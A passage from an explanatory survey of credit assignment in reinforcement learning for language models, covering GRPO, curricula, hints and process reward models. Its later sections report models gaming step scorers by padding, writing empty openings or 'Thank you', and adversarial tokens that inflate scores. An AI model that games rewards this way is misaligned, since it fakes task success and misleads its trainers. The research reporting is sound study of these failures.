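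Third, the equations describe average updates, as if the agent ran a huge number of episodes with a tiny learning rate. Averaging removes the sampling noise that makes a grade given only at the end hard to learn from. In the example where only the 37th choice matters, the average update is 0.25 for that choice and zero for all the others, however many there are. Someone who looked only at average updates would therefore conclude that the irrelevant choices don't make learning harder.

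Putting the noise back would affect the two phases differently. Extra steps wouldn't make the endpoint harder to learn, because apart from the effort penalty, the update to the endpoint depends only on the sum of the agent's random deviations, and the model keeps the typical size of that sum fixed. But the noise in the updates to individual movements would have a variance proportional to the number of steps. The result is plausible for tasks where only the sum of the movements matters, and much less plausible for tasks where each action serves a separate purpose.

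Vastola and Rajan also find a way to avoid the exponential slowdown. If the agent varies its movements toward the target by about as much as the remaining distance, learning time grows only with the cube of the initial distance. The ideal variation depends on the target's location, which the agent doesn't know. But when the target moves between episodes and the agent receives a cue to its position, learning can produce a similar effect by itself. The agent temporarily overreacts or responds wrongly to the cue, which spreads its endpoints more widely and makes hits more common.

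### Language-model agents

Language models now carry out tasks that take dozens of steps, and developers often train them on a single grade for the result. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, this feedback becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

A common training method is GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same task. Every action in attempt *i* receives the same credit:

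$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{average reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO completed 76.7% of tasks that can be done in four steps or fewer, but only 53.5% of those that need more than seven. Credit assignment may explain this gap, but the model also had fewer successes to learn from on the long tasks. Before training, it completed 5.8% of the short tasks and none of the long ones.

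Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence in cases where the model took the same action in the same situation during different attempts. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another. When credit conflicts like this, the model needs many attempts to find the average. The average can still be correct, as it was for the 99 irrelevant choices, which also got conflicting credit.

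The researchers also write that partly successful attempts provide no learning signal, which is true only when every attempt in the group fails. If one succeeds, GRPO makes all the actions in the failed attempts less likely, including the correct ones.

The BEACON method splits each attempt into segments that end at milestones the simulator can detect, such as picking up or heating an object. Each action leading to a completed milestone earns a reward, and actions closer to the milestone earn more. BEACON compares these rewards with those of other attempts that reached the same point, and adds the result to the usual GRPO credit.

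| Method | What it compares | Short tasks | Medium tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Whole attempts | 76.7% | 73.9% | 53.5% |
| GiGPO | Also actions taken in the same state | 90.7% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| BEACON | Also progress toward the same milestone | 96.8% | 87.0% | 92.9% |

GiGPO uses no milestone rewards, yet on long tasks it closes about two-thirds of the gap between GRPO and BEACON. Much of GRPO's weakness therefore comes from how it uses the final grade. BEACON's further gain depends on a simulator that can recognise useful progress, which many real tasks lack.

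A learned value estimate can also give actions individual credit, but it isn't always reliable. PPO, which uses one, completed only 47.4% of the long tasks in the same tests. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) finds that such an estimate can predict returns well overall but rank actions poorly, especially far from the end of a task. Its method, SCALE, predicts the probability of eventual success and gives credit for changes in that probability, much as RUDDER does. SCALE gives less weight to less reliable predictions, and it improved results on five sets of agent tasks.

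Credit for individual steps can also be noisier than credit for the whole attempt, because it comes from fewer comparable cases. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines the two, weighting them according to how unlikely the model's response was under its own policy. This method had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld and a simulated shopping site.

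The starting policy also affects how much an agent learns from a final grade. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, fine-tuned two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on the same 50,000 recorded sessions at a computer terminal. One copy learned to produce only the agent's side of each session, while the other also learned to predict the terminal's output. After fine-tuning, they succeeded in 4.5% and 4.4% of attempts at 89 new terminal tasks. Both then had the same GRPO training, with a pass-or-fail check at the end of each task. The first copy improved to 5.6% and the second to 7.2%. On code-editing tasks, which neither had practised, the first rose from 1.4% to 9.7% and the second from 1.0% to 13.9%.

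With an 8-billion-parameter model, the copy that had learned only the agent's side succeeded on 12.3% of single attempts, slightly more than the 11.0% for the copy also trained to predict the output. With 16 attempts per task, the copy trained to predict the output solved more tasks, 27.0% compared with 23.6%. Zhang and colleagues found that copies trained this way kept trying a wider range of commands during reward training, which gave them more chances to find one that worked.

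## A language model on a puzzle it never solves

A language model can learn from a final grade only if some of its attempts succeed. An ordinary set of training problems may include many that the model fails on every attempt.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers train a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a numerical answer or coding tasks with tests. With GRPO, the group method from the previous section, the model often writes 8 or 16 answers to a problem, and each scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

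If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so every credit is zero and the problem adds nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight are right. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls these all-wrong and all-right sets of answers "silent groups". Other terms in the objective, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model, can still change the parameters, but they contain no information about which answers were better.

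If each answer is correct with probability *p*, the formula for mixed results from the plug-insertion study gives the chance that a group of G answers is mixed:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate per answer | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

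When *p* is small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G*p*, as Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*. Doubling the group size therefore roughly doubles both that chance and the compute used for sampling.

### Where the first successes come from

This training should almost never work if the chain's arithmetic applies to it. A program that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts on average.

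Language models don't start reward training from random behaviour, because they have already been through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text that includes many worked solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) attribute much of the success of outcome rewards to the abilities models gain in pretraining. Before the reward training in Xia and colleagues' study, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct correctly answered 45% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard maths test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 76%. Both models had also been trained to follow instructions. At success rates like these, most groups contain both correct and incorrect answers.

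The average hides many problems on which the model fails every attempt. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of about 14,000 competition problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed all 32 times on 46.6% of them, and the larger Qwen3-8B-Base did so on 25.8%. Some of these problems can be solved, but only rarely. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 32 times in a row 72% of the time.

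In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far beyond the starting model, so every group consisted of failures and the model could not learn. Verma switched to an easier starting task with a path up to harder ones, and the same setup began to improve. Verma's lesson was to check that some early groups contain both successes and failures before trusting a run, and to decide in advance when to stop it.

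A model can earn zero reward for reasons other than the task being too hard. In another of Verma's runs, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every answer before the model finished it. With a limit of 1,024, the reward eventually reached 2.96 out of about 3. *VeriGraph* (2026) reports a similar problem with data-analysis agents, which often broke the required format before they produced anything to grade. Training on example solutions first taught them the format well enough to start earning rewards.

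A training run can also seem stalled while the model is learning. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model because about 70% of the steps had a reward of zero. But the model was improving steadily, and the average reward on the other steps was 0.48.

Verma warns that if good formatting is rewarded separately, a model can earn the full formatting reward while its accuracy stays at zero. Verma's remedy is to count formatting only when the answer is correct. The model then gets nothing for well-formatted wrong answers, but all wrong answers score the same again, so the reward can't help the model reach its first correct answer.

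### Finding a path through a star

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Jatin Prakash of New York University and Anirudh Buvanesh of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, tested which training methods could work when the model never succeeded.

The puzzle uses a star graph, which has a central node with several arms. The model is given a list of which nodes are connected, the centre, and the node at the end of one arm, and it must write out the path from the centre to that end node. On a small graph with three arms, the answer might be "4, 2, 7". The model can reason in writing before it answers, so it can follow one arm to its end and, if that arm is wrong, return to the centre and try another. The puzzle requires almost no outside knowledge, and a program can generate it at any size.

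The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with groups of five answers. On the small graph, with three arms and paths of three nodes, the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. On the large graph, with ten arms and paths of ten nodes, it never produced a correct answer. A model that could follow an arm without mistakes would solve about a tenth of the large graphs by picking an arm at random, so Qwen must also have had trouble following the arms.

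Prakash and Buvanesh compared four methods:

- Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO, which gives each step of the reasoning its own credit.
- Progress rewards, which combine the final grade with step credits based on how well a second model can finish the answer.
- Best-of-N training, which aims for at least one correct answer among several, in the hope of making the answers more varied.

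All four methods learned the small graph, with VinePPO needing fewer updates than Dr. GRPO, but none scored above zero on the large one. Most runs were limited to 24 hours or 1,000 updates, but the two methods with step credits were about five times slower per update, so the researchers let them train about five times longer.

VinePPO failed even though step credits are meant to provide more information than a single grade, because it computes those credits from the same final grade. It stops the answer before and after a step, has the model finish it three times from each point, and credits the step with the change in the success rate, much as RUDDER credits a change in the predicted return. If a useful step raises the rate from 1/3 to 2/3, it gets a credit of 1/3. On the large graph, every completion failed, so every step got a credit of zero. Increasing the number of completions didn't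 help.

Progress rewards can avoid this by using a stronger helper model for the completions. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two helpers. One, trained only on medium graphs with five arms and paths of five nodes, solved about 65% of the large graphs and gave non-zero step credits about 50% of the time. The other, trained on both medium and large graphs, solved about 85% of the large ones and gave non-zero step credits about 60% of the time. The model being trained with these rewards still scored zero, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

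Prakash and Buvanesh think the helpers were too different from the model they were supposed to help. A step can be useful to a helper that already knows how to search the arms but useless to a model that can't continue from there. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the result shows that rewards can vary within a group of failed attempts without the model learning the task from them.

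Best-of-N training failed for another reason, which is that it gives failed answers very large weights when failure is almost certain. Repeatedly making those answers less likely ruined the model's text. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the text stable, but the success rate stayed at zero. Best-of-N training also failed on the medium graphs, which Dr. GRPO could learn.

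Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report similar results for maths problems in *POPE*. They collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding the model for more varied word choices made its output increasingly random but did not help it solve more problems. Training it to produce at least one correct answer among several also did worse than ordinary training.

### Which easier problems help

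Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training problems. They mixed large graphs with an equal number of easier ones:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | Did the model learn the large graph? | What its reasoning looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Five arms, five nodes per path | Yes | – |
| Two arms, five nodes per path | No | Often tried two arms and then gave an answer |
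| Five arms, two nodes per path | No | Looked up the destination in the list and didn't backtrack |
| All three kinds | Yes | – |

In both failed mixtures, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. The methods it had learned worked on the easy graphs because a graph with only two arms requires no further search and a two-node path leaves nothing to follow.

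The medium graphs require the same search as the large ones, on a smaller scale. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model learns skills such as following an arm to its end and backtracking, and can then combine them on a larger graph. The first helper had already shown this by solving 65% of the large graphs without practising on any. They advise including every easier version available, because it's hard to know in advance which one the model will learn the right method from.

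They had deliberately left out the most common remedy, training the model on correct worked answers before reward training begins. When they tried it on the same puzzle, it helped too. They caution that they studied only one kind of puzzle, and that their approach needs easier versions the model can sometimes solve.

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result with competition maths. They trained a model on 256 hard problems together with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The number of hard problems solved rose faster at first than when the model trained on the hard problems alone, but levelled off lower. Mixing in problems with a 60% success rate was worse still.

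They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which training favours problems that already bring reward and holds back progress on the rest. The policy gradient for the chain shows why this can happen. For a problem that needs one correct choice, the gradient is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at a success rate of 30% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. The easier problem's gradient on the model's shared parameters is therefore about 200 times as large. This helps if both problems need the same skill, but otherwise the easy problem can pull the parameters in a direction that is useless or harmful for the hard one. In a test with only two problems, an unrelated easy problem held back learning on the hard one much more than a closely related one did.

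The two studies are compatible if a shared method is what matters. All the star graphs are instances of one puzzle, whereas two competition problems may have little in common beyond being maths. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It adapts *Manufactoria*, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, into a new programming language. The target puzzles asked for a program that accepts tapes containing a particular colour sequence. After some basic puzzles, the model practised on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty. It mastered the target puzzles almost completely after practising on more general colour patterns, but not after practising on puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers.

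Later work builds such connections into the problems. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on linked easy, medium and hard versions of a coding problem with training on unrelated problems of the same difficulty. The linked versions led to better results on medium and hard questions.

*Question Begets Question* (2026) generates new maths problems from old ones as the model improves. It works best with old problems that the model solves in 8 to 15 of 16 attempts. Variants of harder problems tended to produce groups of attempts with no successes, so starting from the hardest problems was counterproductive.

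### Starting from a hint

Another option keeps the hard problem but makes the first success easier to reach. Qu and colleagues' method, POPE, gives the model the beginning of a human solution. It tests beginnings of several lengths and chooses the shortest one from which the model, before this training, succeeds at least once. Half the training problems include this help. The model learns only from its own attempts and never trains to reproduce the human's text.

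This is close to starting a robot partway along a successful path, but the starting point doesn't move back during training, so the model has to apply what it learns to the unaided problem on its own. Qu and colleagues think it can do so because it often restates and reconsiders the given steps, and so practises reasoning it could have reached without help. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the given text. It then did better on problems with help but worse on the same problems without it.

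POPE raised the share of hard training problems solved within 16 attempts by 10 percentage points. On recent competition problems, its best single-attempt score was 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the beginnings of correct solutions collected earlier, and finds that a fairly small collection is enough.

Xia and colleagues train a second model to write the hints. Their method, HiLL, steps in only when all eight answers to a question are wrong:

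1. The hint model reads the question, one of the failed answers and a correct solution, then writes four hints. Hints that give away the answer receive a penalty.
2. The first model tries the question eight times with each valid hint.
3. The program scores the hints, and the best useful one supplies the group that the first model learns from.
4. The hint model also trains on those scores, so its hints can change as the first model improves.

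A hint that does most of the work will produce successes, but the model may learn little that it can use later. Xia and colleagues therefore measure how much a correct answer τ depends on the hint *h* for question *q*:

$$\rho = \log \pi(\tau \mid q,h) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q)$$

If the answer is equally likely with and without the hint, ρ is zero. Averaged over correct answers, ρ gives a lower bound on the success rate without the hint:

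$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho}$$

where $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint. For example, if $p_h$ is 50% and ρ is 3, the unaided success rate is at least 2.5%.

The hint's reward is the chance of a mixed group multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the reliance ρ grows. The researchers divide ρ by the length of the answer, so the bound no longer applies to the result. A reliance of 0.05 per token adds up to 50 over 1,000 tokens, which makes the bound practically zero. The factor is better understood as a sensible preference for less intrusive hints than as a guarantee that learning will transfer.

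The reliance penalty did change the hints. For one geometry problem, HiLL's hint with the penalty was to describe a point with a parameter and then eliminate the parameter, and the model succeeded in 13% of attempts. Without the penalty, the hint set up the coordinates and equations, and the model succeeded in 38%.

The table gives average scores on six maths tests, taken without hints:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
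|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| SAGE, in which the model writes its own hints | 23.9% | 42.3% |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| HiLL | 24.6% | 44.2% |

HiLL's steps took 3.8 times as long as GRPO's on the Llama model and 2.6 times as long on the Qwen model. Every method ran for the same number of steps, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap GRPO could close with the same computing time.

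### Learning from failed answers

Guo and colleagues' LatentRevise is designed to turn a failed answer into a successful one. It takes the first 80% of the answer and adjusts its *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Over ten steps, the adjustments make the known correct answer more likely and the original wrong ending less likely, while staying close to the original text. The model then writes a new ending. If this ending reaches the correct answer, the program converts the adjusted embeddings back into tokens and adds the whole solution to the group.

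This produced at least one correct solution for about 40% of the problems that previously had none. The new endings were often longer and included corrections such as "wait, let me reconsider".

Because the method uses the correct answer, it could encode that answer in the embeddings. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues restrict each adjusted embedding to a mixture of real token embeddings. When they replaced this procedure with an unrestricted one, the model trained on the results solved 26% of test problems within 32 attempts, compared with 54% for the full method and 47% before training. Checking the final answer was evidently not enough to ensure that a solution was worth learning from.

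They also compared LatentRevise with simply sampling more answers. The figures are for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained only on problems it had failed 32 times out of 32:

| Method | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 16.1% | 46.7% | – |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7% | 44.8% | 5.8 hours |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 50.7% | 9.6 hours |
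| GRPO with LatentRevise | 18.1% | 53.5% | 7.2 hours |

Larger groups helped GRPO considerably, which suggests that the model could solve some of these problems given more attempts. LatentRevise did slightly better than GRPO with larger groups, and took less time. Its advantage was also small when the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on the full training set, where LatentRevise scored 35.8% in one attempt and GRPO with larger groups scored 34.3%.

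Failed answers are simpler to tell apart on some coding tasks, because a program that fails overall can still pass some of its tests. On the colour-sequence puzzles, Sun and colleagues' model had failed all 128 attempts, and it learned nothing from GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. It began to improve when rewarded for the share of tests passed, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test.

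The researchers then used this partial reward only as a warm-up and switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to almost 100%. Each step used 768 programs, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have given the model slightly less than one success per step to learn from. The warm-up only had to make successes common enough for the model to learn the task from the all-or-nothing reward.

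*RLVP* (2026) also distinguishes between failed coding attempts by giving small bonuses for running tests or making measurable progress and penalties for destructive commands. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a learned scorer of reasoning steps only when every attempt in a group fails, because models can game such scorers when they supply the main reward.

### Moving attempts to harder questions

A fix that takes less computing is to vary the number of attempts per question. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs in which more than 35% of questions produced no correct answers. Its method, AERO, allows up to 16 answers per question but starts with eight. If all eight fail, it generates two more at a time until one succeeds or the total reaches 16. For questions with a few successes, it discards some of the failures before the update, which saves more computing.

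Some questions still have no successes. For these, AERO replaces the observed success rate with

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2}$$

where *c* is the number of correct answers out of *n*. Eight failures give an estimate of 0.1, so each failure scores below the estimate and the update is no longer zero. But it pushes down all the failures alike, much like the −1 for a mistake on the chain, and doesn't indicate which one was closest to working.

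AERO used about 48% less computing than GRPO for the same total number of answers, with equal or slightly better accuracy. It also increased the share of questions with at least one success by 26%. Reallocating attempts saves computing when successes are rare, but it can't help when the success rate is zero. *ThinkPrior* tries to avoid the exploratory attempts as well, by predicting each question's difficulty before the model answers it.

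### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether reward training gives language models new abilities or mostly makes them use existing ones more reliably, and Sun and colleagues summarise both positions. Yue and colleagues found that trained models do better on the first attempt, but that the original models catch up or overtake them when both get many attempts. Wu and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that training can't take a model beyond its original limits. But the ProRL project reported that longer training extended what a model could do on puzzles it had initially done badly on.

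The sceptics are right that plain GRPO cannot learn a task by training on it alone if the model starts with no successes, because there is nothing to reinforce. But Prakash and Buvanesh's model learned the large graph from final grades, without worked solutions or partial credit, once the training mixture included medium graphs. A sceptic could reply that the model already had the component skills and only learned to combine them. Even so, the trained model could solve a puzzle that the original had never solved.

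More failed attempts also give stronger evidence that a model can never solve a problem. If it fails 128 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. With 256 failures, the limit is 1.2%. Training that raises such a rate to 50% is very useful, but the model may already have been able to solve the problem occasionally.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the share of problems that models could solve within 256 attempts. Across five models, ordinary reward training lowered this share by 0.5 percentage points on average, which supports the sceptics. Their method raised it by 9.8 points. In each of three rounds, they found problems near or just beyond the model's limit, trained the model on a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO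 on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The limit clearly moved, but the teacher's solutions may have supplied new methods that reward training then made reliable.

Partial credit doesn't always lead a model to a full solution either. On a harder *Manufactoria* family called PREPEND, Sun and colleagues' model learned to pass somewhat more of the individual tests, then stalled without ever writing a program that passed them all.

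## Step-by-step rewards for mathematical reasoning

A program that fails can still pass some of its tests, but a maths problem usually has only one answer to check. If the answer is wrong, the check doesn't show how much of the reasoning was sound. Some developers therefore train a second language model, called a *process reward model*, to score each step of a solution. Its scores can differ between solutions with wrong answers and can help locate the step that went wrong.

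### Training a model to grade steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human graders mark each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A model trained on it estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A solution with five steps at 0.95 scores 0.77, but if one of those steps is at 0.1 instead, it scores 0.08.

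Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions, but not to train the model that wrote them. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the highest-scoring of 100 solutions was right 72.9% of the time. Choosing with a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct gave 63.8%, and a majority vote gave 61.3%. Choosing is a much easier test of a scorer than training, because the model that wrote the solutions had not learned what scores highly.

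Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps automatically. A model finishes the solution eight times from each step, and the step counts as good if at least one attempt reaches the correct answer. A finer version scores the step by the share of attempts that succeed. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computation by using binary search to find the first mistake. If no attempt succeeds from the middle of the solution, the mistake is probably in the first half. Each round of attempts halves the steps left to search, so a 16-step solution needs about four rounds instead of 16.

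These labels measure the model's chance of still reaching the right answer after a step, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts will succeed and the step will be labeled good. A sound step can also be labeled bad if the model is too weak to finish the solution from it.

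Math-Shepherd did use the scores for training, with a reward after every step. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH problems. Training on a learned score for the whole solution gave 81.8% and 31.3%. The step scores therefore helped, but they were compared with another learned score, not with a simple check of the answer.

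### Why DeepSeek dropped them

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1, but gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, individual steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing and complicates training.

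DeepSeek describes its failure in one paragraph, without measurements, and says the failure doesn't prove the approach can't work. DeepSeek found the scorers useful for ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using fixed rules that rewarded the model based on its final answer and format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A model that starts at 15.6% already has successes to learn from, so it needs partial credit much less than a model that always fails.

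### Adding up the scores

One way to game a step scorer requires no mistake by the scorer at all. Suppose it gives 0.9 to each sound step, 0.1 to a wrong one and 0.99 to a harmless opening remark:

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, in 4 steps | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus 6 steps that restate earlier ones | 9.0 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, in 10 steps with one mistake | 8.2 | 0.1 |
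| An opening remark and nothing else | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the reward is the sum of the scores, the model gets 5.4 for repeating itself, and a long wrong solution gets more than a short correct one. Using the lowest score removes both problems, but then the opening remark gets the highest reward in the table. Rewarding changes in the score would also stop the padding, because a restatement doesn't change the score. The rewards would cancel as they do in potential-based shaping.

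Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum and the minimum in training. Under the sum, the credit for a step is its own score plus all later scores. Under the minimum, if *w* is the worst of the *n* steps, the credit for step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

In practice they use a smooth version of this rule, which gives more weight to lower scores.

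Their scorer gives bad steps negative scores, but summing the scores still taught the model to plan without solving anything. In one wrong solution from their training data, the first three steps only planned the work. Summing gave these steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave the first real mistake −1.07. Training on those credits makes planning more likely and attempting the solution less likely. With the minimum rule, all nine steps got negative credit, and the first mistake got the lowest.

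The runs with summed scores collapsed at training step 25, even when Cheng and colleagues also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems. With the minimum rule and no answer checks, a 7-billion-parameter maths model became about as accurate as one trained on answer checks alone, and needed about 30% as many training steps. Around training step 270, though, its accuracy fell sharply while the scores for its reasoning steps kept rising. Cheng and colleagues report the best saved version from each run, so the model's reported accuracy comes from before the collapse.

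The model ended up writing "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all instead of a solution. The scorer processes text from beginning to end, so it gives a harmless remark a high score because it can't take into account that no solution follows. Changing how the baseline was calculated led to another failure. The new baseline penalized solutions with more steps, so the model learned to write its whole solution as one enormous step.

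Combining the minimum rule with answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. This mixture averaged 53.3% on five maths tests, compared with 48.3% for answer checks alone, although almost all of the difference came from one contest. On two other starting models, the mixture scored about 3 and 4 points higher than answer checks alone.

Summing doesn't always cause a collapse so quickly. Math-Shepherd also rewarded every step, and its models improved. One possible reason is that its penalty for drifting from the starting model had a weight of 0.04, compared with 0.001 in Cheng's experiments.

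Counting other kinds of partial credit can also go wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for matching points people made. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, so the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell.

### Newer step scorers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with step scores as the only reward. One scorer, from the Qwen family, is designed to find the first mistake, so they used the lowest step score in each answer as the reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. Every answer then consisted only of "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step".

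Another scorer, Skywork, estimates the chance of eventual success, so the researchers used its score for the last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above about 4%. To find out what the model had learned, they reworded its answers to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, since the model still got almost everything wrong.

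A stronger starting model might have done better. This one almost never solved an AIME problem, so rewarding only correct answers would have reinforced very little. But partial credit looks most attractive for models that nearly always fail, and here it was easier for the model to get a high score than to solve the problem.

A scorer that resisted one kind of attack could still be vulnerable to another. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100 meaningless tokens to add to wrong solutions, and raised the score the small Skywork model gave them from 0.24 to 0.95. The same search didn't work against the Qwen scorer, but that scorer still failed completely in training.

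Ordinary accuracy tests can miss these weaknesses. According to *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), they measure how well a scorer finds errors in existing solutions, not how it behaves when a model writes solutions to get a higher score. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public scorers on solutions altered in ways that should not affect the correct labels. Two scorers were most sensitive to extra steps and two to a step's position. A scorer that did better than another on ordinary solutions could do worse on the altered ones.

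The most encouraging result comes from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026), which trains a scorer without human step labels or known answers. A general language model reads a batch of solutions with a plus or minus sign after each step. The probabilities it assigns to those signs show how plausible each proposed location for the first mistake is. The scorer learns to choose the most plausible locations across the whole batch.

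They then used it in Cheng's minimum-rule training, alongside a scorer trained on human labels for the same solutions:

| Model in training | Scorer with human labels | Scorer without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Collapsed within 50 updates | No gaming seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Collapsed after several hundred updates | No gaming seen |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gamed | Gamed |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, training with the label-free scorer also led to accuracy about 4 points higher than training with answer checks. The two scorers were almost equally good at choosing the best of eight finished solutions, so that test would not have predicted the difference in training. Gadetsky and colleagues don't know exactly why their scorer held up better. Its failure on the third model suggests that it can still be gamed, though this takes longer.

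### Penalties for checkable mistakes

An alternative is to reward or penalize only what a program can check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned step scorer brings back the gaming that answer checks were supposed to remove. It instead checks each step of a program against the types of data that step should accept and produce. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to label steps, then trains a model on those labels to grade proofs in ordinary language. The labels have a firmer basis, but the final grader is still a learned model.

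*RLVP*, a July 2026 proposal subtitled *Penalize the Path, Reward the Outcome*, is based on the observation that a program can often recognise a bad action more easily than progress. For example, deleting a database is easy to detect, but it's much harder to tell whether a half-finished repair is going well.

The argument uses the variation in reward within a group of attempts. If O is the outcome reward, Φ is the extra credit or penalty and β is its weight, then

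$$\mathrm{Var}(O+\beta\Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

If every attempt fails, the first and last terms are zero, and any signal must come from the variance of Φ. A reward for progress therefore helps only if some attempts get further than others. A penalty helps if some attempts contain the forbidden action and others don't, which is common early in training.

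Variation is necessary here, but it isn't enough. On the large star graphs, step credits varied and the model still learned nothing.

The paper tests the half of the argument about progress rewards on software repair and theorem proving. For software repair, the natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests that the agent fixes. Two-thirds of the 48 tasks had only one such test, so partial credit was impossible. On the others, a 30-billion-parameter model fixed no tests in any of 156 attempts, so the progress reward would have been zero every time. A developer can check for this problem with a few trial attempts before paying for training.

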